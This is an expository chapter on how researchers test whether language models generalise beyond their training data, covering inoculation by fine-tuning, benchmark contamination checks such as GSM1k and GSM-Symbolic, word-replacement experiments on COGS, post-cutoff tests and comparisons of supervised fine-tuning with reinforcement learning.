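"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" (Liu et al., 2019) reports the effect of further training two NLI models on small numbers of examples from tests made by altering MNLI. One test adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true". Training on only 100 examples of either kind closed over 90% of the gap between ESIM's scores on that test and on MNLI, without lowering its MNLI score. Further training helped neither model much on misspelled words, even when ESIM had access to individual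 letters. It also helped little on premises with "and true is true" added five times, but ESIM had started only 2.5 points below its MNLI score there, so it had little room to improve.

On a test with numbers, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap between ESIM's scores on the test and on MNLI, but lowered its accuracy on MNLI. ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that 35% of the test's hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", that 95% of those have the label "neutral", and that three simple rules scored above 80%. On adversarial SQuAD, training on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap for BiDAF but lowered its score on the original SQuAD by 7%, probably because BiDAF learned to ignore the last sentence. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports a similar trade-off in inference from tables, where training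 on 100 to 300 altered examples improved scores on altered data and lowered them on the original tests.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can close the gap on "and true is true" by learning to ignore those four words and might still fail if the added words were "and snow is white". Researchers can check for this by inoculating with one phrase and testing with another. They also learn little from the method when nearly all the harder examples have the same label, since a model can then close the gap by always predicting that label.

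### A protocol for a length split

Suppose researchers want to know whether a sentiment classifier trained on reviews of up to 20 words also works on longer ones. The sizes and scores below are invented.

1. **Equal label shares.** The researchers discard reviews at random until half are positive and half negative in every set they use.
2. **Separate validation and test sets.** They train on 20,000 short reviews and keep 2,000 others for validation and 2,000 for testing. They also set aside 2,000 reviews of 21 to 30 words for validation and 2,000 of 31 to 40 words for the final test. They choose settings by accuracy on the two validation sets and don't look at the test scores until they have finished.
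3. **A random control of the same size.** They train a second model on 20,000 reviews of all lengths, chosen at random from those not set aside, and choose its settings in the same way. Both models take the same tests. The control sees more words in total, so a careful researcher would add another with fewer reviews and the same number of words.
4. **Several seeds.** They train each model ten times. If scores on long reviews have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.3.
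5. **A check that the task is solvable.** People who haven't seen the labels classify 200 short and 200 long reviews. With data generated from a grammar, a rule-based learner like the one Geiger and colleagues used can do this job.
6. **A split for the suspected confound.** Long reviews contain more words that never occur in the short training reviews. The researchers therefore make a second split from short reviews only, with the same share of unseen words in its test set. Other short reviews that contain those words go only into the training set of a matching control.

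| Test | Restricted training | Control | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | 92% | 91% | 96% |
| Reviews of 31 to 40 words | 78% | 87% | 95% |
| Short reviews with unseen words | 88% | 91% | not tested |

A researcher with only the first model would report a drop of 14 points, from 92% to 78%. The control scores 87% on the same long reviews, so only 9 points come from leaving long reviews out of training. The other 5 arise because long reviews are harder than short ones for this kind of model, even though people find them almost as easy.

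On the second split, unseen words lowered the score by 3 points with no change in review length. They may explain about a third of the 9-point gap, though they could lower the score more in long reviews than in short ones. The other 6 points could come from length itself or from something else that changes with it, such as how late in the review the writer gives a verdict. To find out, the researchers would need another split in which all the reviews are the same length, but the verdict comes early in the training reviews and late in the test reviews.

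## Held-out tests for models whose training data are unknown

A test is out of distribution only in relation to some training data. In a length split, researchers choose the training reviews, so they know that the model has trained on no long ones for the task. Developers of large language models pretrain them on much of the public web and seldom publish a full list of the contents, so researchers can't be certain that any published test is out of distribution for these models. Boglioni and colleagues, for example, could not establish whether their models had already been trained on the NLI datasets they used as out-of-distribution tests.

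One solution is to study a model whose training data are known. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a model with 25 million parameters from scratch on generated stories that should contain no typing errors, so a misspelled word is almost certainly new to it. However, the results are weak evidence about how a model trained on many misspelled web pages would behave.

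### What a model may already have seen

The most direct problem is a leaked test item, which lets a model recall the answer instead of working it out. Developers often search their training data for long runs of words that also occur in a test and delete the matches, but this misses reworded copies. To study this kind of contamination, *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) rewords the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and trains models on the reworded versions. Each version keeps the original numbers and answer.

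Researchers without access to the training data can look for signs of memorisation in a model's probabilities. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a method called CoDeC, which puts other items from the same dataset in front of a test item. This normally makes the test item easier to predict, so CoDeC counts the item as memorised if it becomes harder to predict. The method flagged 28.2% of GSM8K for Qwen3-4B and 78.1% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with 1.3% for Pythia-1.4B, whose training data are older than GSM8K. It flagged nothing in a new set called GSM8K+. Pythia's training data are also older than MATH, a set of competition problems, but CoDeC flagged 14.9% of MATH for that model. Some of these must be false alarms, unless the original competition problems were already online.

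A model can also be trained on examples from the same source as a test without having seen the test itself. OpenAI included part of the GSM8K and MATH training sets in GPT-4's training data and checked that GSM8K's test questions were not there. GPT-4 could still learn how GSM8K questions are worded and what kind of answer they require. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) recommends interpreting the GSM8K score as "in-between true few-shot transfer and full benchmark-specific tuning", where few-shot means solving a task from a few examples in the prompt.

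In some tests, only the combination of familiar elements is supposed to be new. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, studied models that match pictures with captions. On artificial data, where they knew which combinations each model had seen, accuracy fell steadily as the share of new combinations rose. For real benchmarks, they had to estimate that share from the overlap with COCO, a collection of captioned images that they used as a substitute for the training data.

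### Replacing held-out words with new ones

Familiar words cause a similar problem in COGS. Its training set uses "hedgehog" only as a subject, but T5's pretraining data will have included many sentences about people seeing and feeding hedgehogs. Orhan (2021) reported strong results for pretrained models on COGS, including about 83% for T5-base, in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*.

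*Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) compares this with an experiment in which children had to give the plural of an invented word, "wug". If the word had been "slug", a child who said "slugs" might only have been remembering that plural. The paper therefore replaces COGS's held-out words and fine-tunes T5-base again.

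They tried two kinds of replacement. The first was an invented string such as "bahufowu", which T5 breaks into familiar pieces. They checked that these strings did not occur in T5's pretraining text by searching it. The second was a new symbol with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. They also tested the replacements in the roles that T5 had seen in fine-tuning, to measure how hard the replacements were in themselves.

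| Held-out words | Whole generalisation set | Words in new roles | Same words in familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings (four types) | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New embeddings, random starting values | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New embeddings, average of existing ones | 6% | 7% | 38% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the earlier scores overestimated compositional generalisation. The results with invented strings support only part of this. For all four types, T5 did at least as well with the words in new roles as in familiar ones, so its lower score seems to come from trouble with unfamiliar words rather than with new roles. The new embeddings are better evidence, since accuracy fell from 79% in familiar roles to 37% in new ones. About 97% of T5's answers in the new-role cases contained a new symbol, so it was able to produce them.

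With new embeddings, pretraining hurt performance. A smaller T5 scored 75% without pretraining and 28% in its public, fully pretrained version. But scores did not fall steadily with more pretraining. Versions pretrained on 50 million and 100 million tokens of Wikipedia scored 52% and 79%, and the public version was trained on a different corpus. Sun and colleagues found that their word replacements lowered the accuracy of pretrained models but not of models without pretraining.

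Orhan found that pretraining only on other languages, or only on program code, also improved scores on SCAN and COGS, which are in English, so knowing the words cannot explain all of the benefit of pretraining. Kim and colleagues note that the right replacement for a familiar word depends on what is being tested. Invented strings resemble the new names and terms that users type, while new embeddings test whether a model applies a rule regardless of how it represents the word.

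### Newly written tests: GSM1k

If an old test may have leaked into a model's training data, researchers can write a new one to the same specification, as Miller and colleagues did for SQuAD. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, was written entirely by people.

1. Annotators saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps. The numbers of steps followed GSM8K's distribution.
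2. Reviewers checked the problems, and other annotators solved them without seeing the answers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived this stage, and 1,375 passed a final audit.
3. The researchers dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

They then tested models on both sets, using a prompt with five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. The last column gives the gap for a prompt whose examples did not come from GSM8K.

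| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 79.2% | 79.3% | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

For a model that scores about 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of up to three points between GSM8K and GSM1k. The gaps for the first three models are too large to be due to chance, but the gap clearly depends on the prompt too. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored three points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K with the first prompt and 6.4 points lower with the second, which also raised its GSM8K score from 19% to 76%.

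A gap doesn't prove that test questions leaked. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that GSM1k might be harder in some way that nobody matched, or that a model might have adapted to GSM8K's style without seeing its test questions. The checks on difficulty were fairly weak. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, about 57 in total from GSM8K and 61 from GSM1k, too few to rule out a difference of several points. Zhang and colleagues also tested models older than GSM8K, but a model like GPT-2 XL solved less than 1% of either set, so its scores can't show which is harder.

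The differences between models are better evidence. Math-Shepherd lost seven points on GSM1k, while Gemini Pro, which had a similar GSM8K score, scored almost the same on both tests. If GSM1k were simply harder, Gemini Pro should have lost accuracy too.

Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage by measuring the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to GSM8K's test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. The paper gives the strength of this relation as 0.36, but calls it a correlation in one place and a squared correlation in another. The reported p-value of 0.03 and Kendall's τ of 0.29 fit a correlation of 0.36, which accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the rankings.

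Results for individual models also suggest other causes of the gap. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test set a relatively low probability. Its training included a second model that scored solution steps, which may have passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models had hardly any gap, even though their public training data contain a few GSM8K examples. Developers can also widen a gap without any leak if they collect training data similar to GSM8K or pick the version of a model that scores best on it.

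A model with no gap may not have been trained on the test questions, or it may be good enough at arithmetic that training on them made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation for the strongest models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company seems unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for only that model.

Errors in GSM8K may also hide small gaps between scores on GSM8K and GSM1k. GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version used in *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026), leaves out 110 of the 1,319 test problems and changes some answers. GSM1k probably has fewer errors, because its makers discarded any problem on which two solvers disagreed. A model that reasons correctly loses points on GSM8K's wrong answers, which could cancel out a small gain from memorisation.

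By late 2024 GSM1k had become too easy to separate the best models. On the leaderboard in Scale AI's *Math*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.6%, and four other models scored above 95%. Having people extract the final answers, instead of scoring them automatically, raised Claude 3 Opus from 82.4% to 95.2%, so most of its errors under automatic scoring had been formatting errors. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025. It had promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, and the dataset is now public on its *gsm1k* page. A newer model may therefore have trained on both GSM8k and GSM1k, in which case similar scores on the two would be no evidence against contamination.

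### Altered versions of known problems: GSM-Symbolic

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is expensive, and once they are public, later models may be trained on them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Each template has conditions that keep the question sensible, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. A program made 50 variants of each question, giving 50 test sets of 100 questions.

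GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark and on 50 new sets made by changing the names and numbers in those questions. For 21 of the models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new sets. Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Adding steps to the questions also lowered accuracy. The paper suggests that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

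The scores also varied between sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The models solved some versions of a question and failed on others, but random slips alone could cause this much variation. A model with an 80% chance of solving each question would have scores on sets of 100 with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart.

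Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a statistical model that allows for some templates being harder than others:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of being a variant + difficulty of the template.

The effect of being a variant was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. That is well above the one that chance would produce on average, but all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than their variants, every model would seem to get worse.

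The numbers give a reason to think that they were easier. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. They measured the load of numbers in a question as

γ = Σ log₁₀(n),

where n runs over the whole numbers written as digits. A question about a 3-page letter to 2 friends has a γ of 0.78. With 30 pages and 20 friends, it would be 2.78, although the reasoning is the same. Once they added γ to the statistical model, the effect of being a variant was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

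When the prompt was changed so that phi-2 wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, the model's performance drop on the variants was no longer significant, so the drop was probably due to calculation errors. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the only explanation found was that the models were repeating patterns from their training data.

This reanalysis weakens the original conclusion but doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of three points would often not be statistically significant. Długosz and colleagues also left out closed models, recent models and the questions with irrelevant clauses, which were the most striking part of the original study.

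In that part, called GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a detail that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For example, a question might ask how many eggs a farmer collected over two days and mention that five of them were brown. A model that subtracts the five gets the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and it did not recover when the prompt included solved examples with similar irrelevant details. Neither larger numbers nor chance can explain a drop of that size. However, school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so some people might also assume the detail matters. The test needs a human comparison like the one Jia and Liang made for adversarial SQuAD.

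These scores are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models. Suresh and colleagues later tested the effect of small changes by adding typing errors to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With errors in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini. Raising the share to 75% of the words lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by only another 6 points. If the errors alone had caused the first drop, we would expect fifteen times as many to lower accuracy much further, so another difference between the clean and altered runs may have contributed.

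A drop in accuracy on altered problems is evidence of memorisation only if the new versions are no harder than the old ones. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model isn't reproducing stored answers, since the answers have changed. But it may still have learned the method from a solution to the original question in its training data, because every variant needs the same steps.

### Tests dated after training

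Researchers can avoid leaked test items by using material that appeared after a model's training data ended. This is a split by date in which the model's developer, rather than the researcher, chose the cutoff. As with other splits by date, the later material may also be harder or cover different subjects, and new problems can closely resemble old ones.

Such a test also stops being held out once developers train newer models on its solution. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. Two of the models had not seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

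The newer two models' higher scores are not evidence that they are better at inventing methods, because the test mainly measured whether they could apply a method they had read about. The first two models had to come up with a method as well as make it work. Even the models that knew the idea could not fully solve the task, so some of the difficulty must lie in carrying it out, which helps explain the earlier failures.

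A model can't have forgotten the answers to a test written after its training cutoff, because it never saw them in training. A low score may mean that the model generalises poorly, or just that the task is hard. To tell which, researchers could give the same model tasks of similar difficulty from before and after its cutoff. A high score on the later tasks is good evidence of generalisation for that model, provided that it could not look up the answers during the test.

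### Known fine-tuning on top of unknown pretraining

Researchers can control how they fine-tune a model even when they don't know what data it was pretrained on. If they fine-tune two copies of the same model in different ways, any consistent difference between the copies must come from the fine-tuning, because both had the same pretraining.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used this design in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* to compare reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They fine-tuned an image-reading version of Llama 3.2 on two tasks. In a card game, it had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. In a navigation task, it had to follow directions through city streets.

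The tests changed either a rule or the visual input. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in one test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The navigation model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. For the visual tests, the card model trained on black suits and was tested on red ones, and the navigation model trained on routes in New York and was tested on other cities. Before the comparison, every model had a short round of SFT to teach it the answer format.

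| Change between training and test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Kind of direction (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Colour of the suits (images) | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City (images) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved all four scores, and SFT lowered them all. But in the rule tests, the SFT models could take a shortcut by ignoring the rule stated in the prompt, because that rule was the same in every training example. The DataAlchemy models could ignore the second instruction in the same way.

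Lin, Sang and colleagues tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), using the card game and a box-pushing puzzle. When they varied the instructions during SFT, the models followed new ones much better. Training on written-out reasoning also helped with harder problems, such as games with five cards. Models trained with both changes matched or beat those trained with RL. SFT therefore seems to have failed in the original study largely because of the training examples rather than supervised training itself.

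RL may also have taught the models less of a general rule than the title suggests. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), Jin, Lv and colleagues found that, on a changed version of the card game, RL mostly restored accuracy lost during SFT. RL raised a Llama model's accuracy from 9.0% to 15.4%, but it could not fully repair models that SFT had severely overfitted.

In this design, the score after fine-tuning must be compared with the score before it. If a model scores 80.8% on a changed task before fine-tuning and 1.3% after, the fine-tuning has damaged or hidden an ability the model had. If the score rises, the fine-tuning has helped, but the ability may still come from pretraining. A model that had already learned the layout of many cities from text and pictures on the web might need RL only to learn how to use that knowledge in the task.
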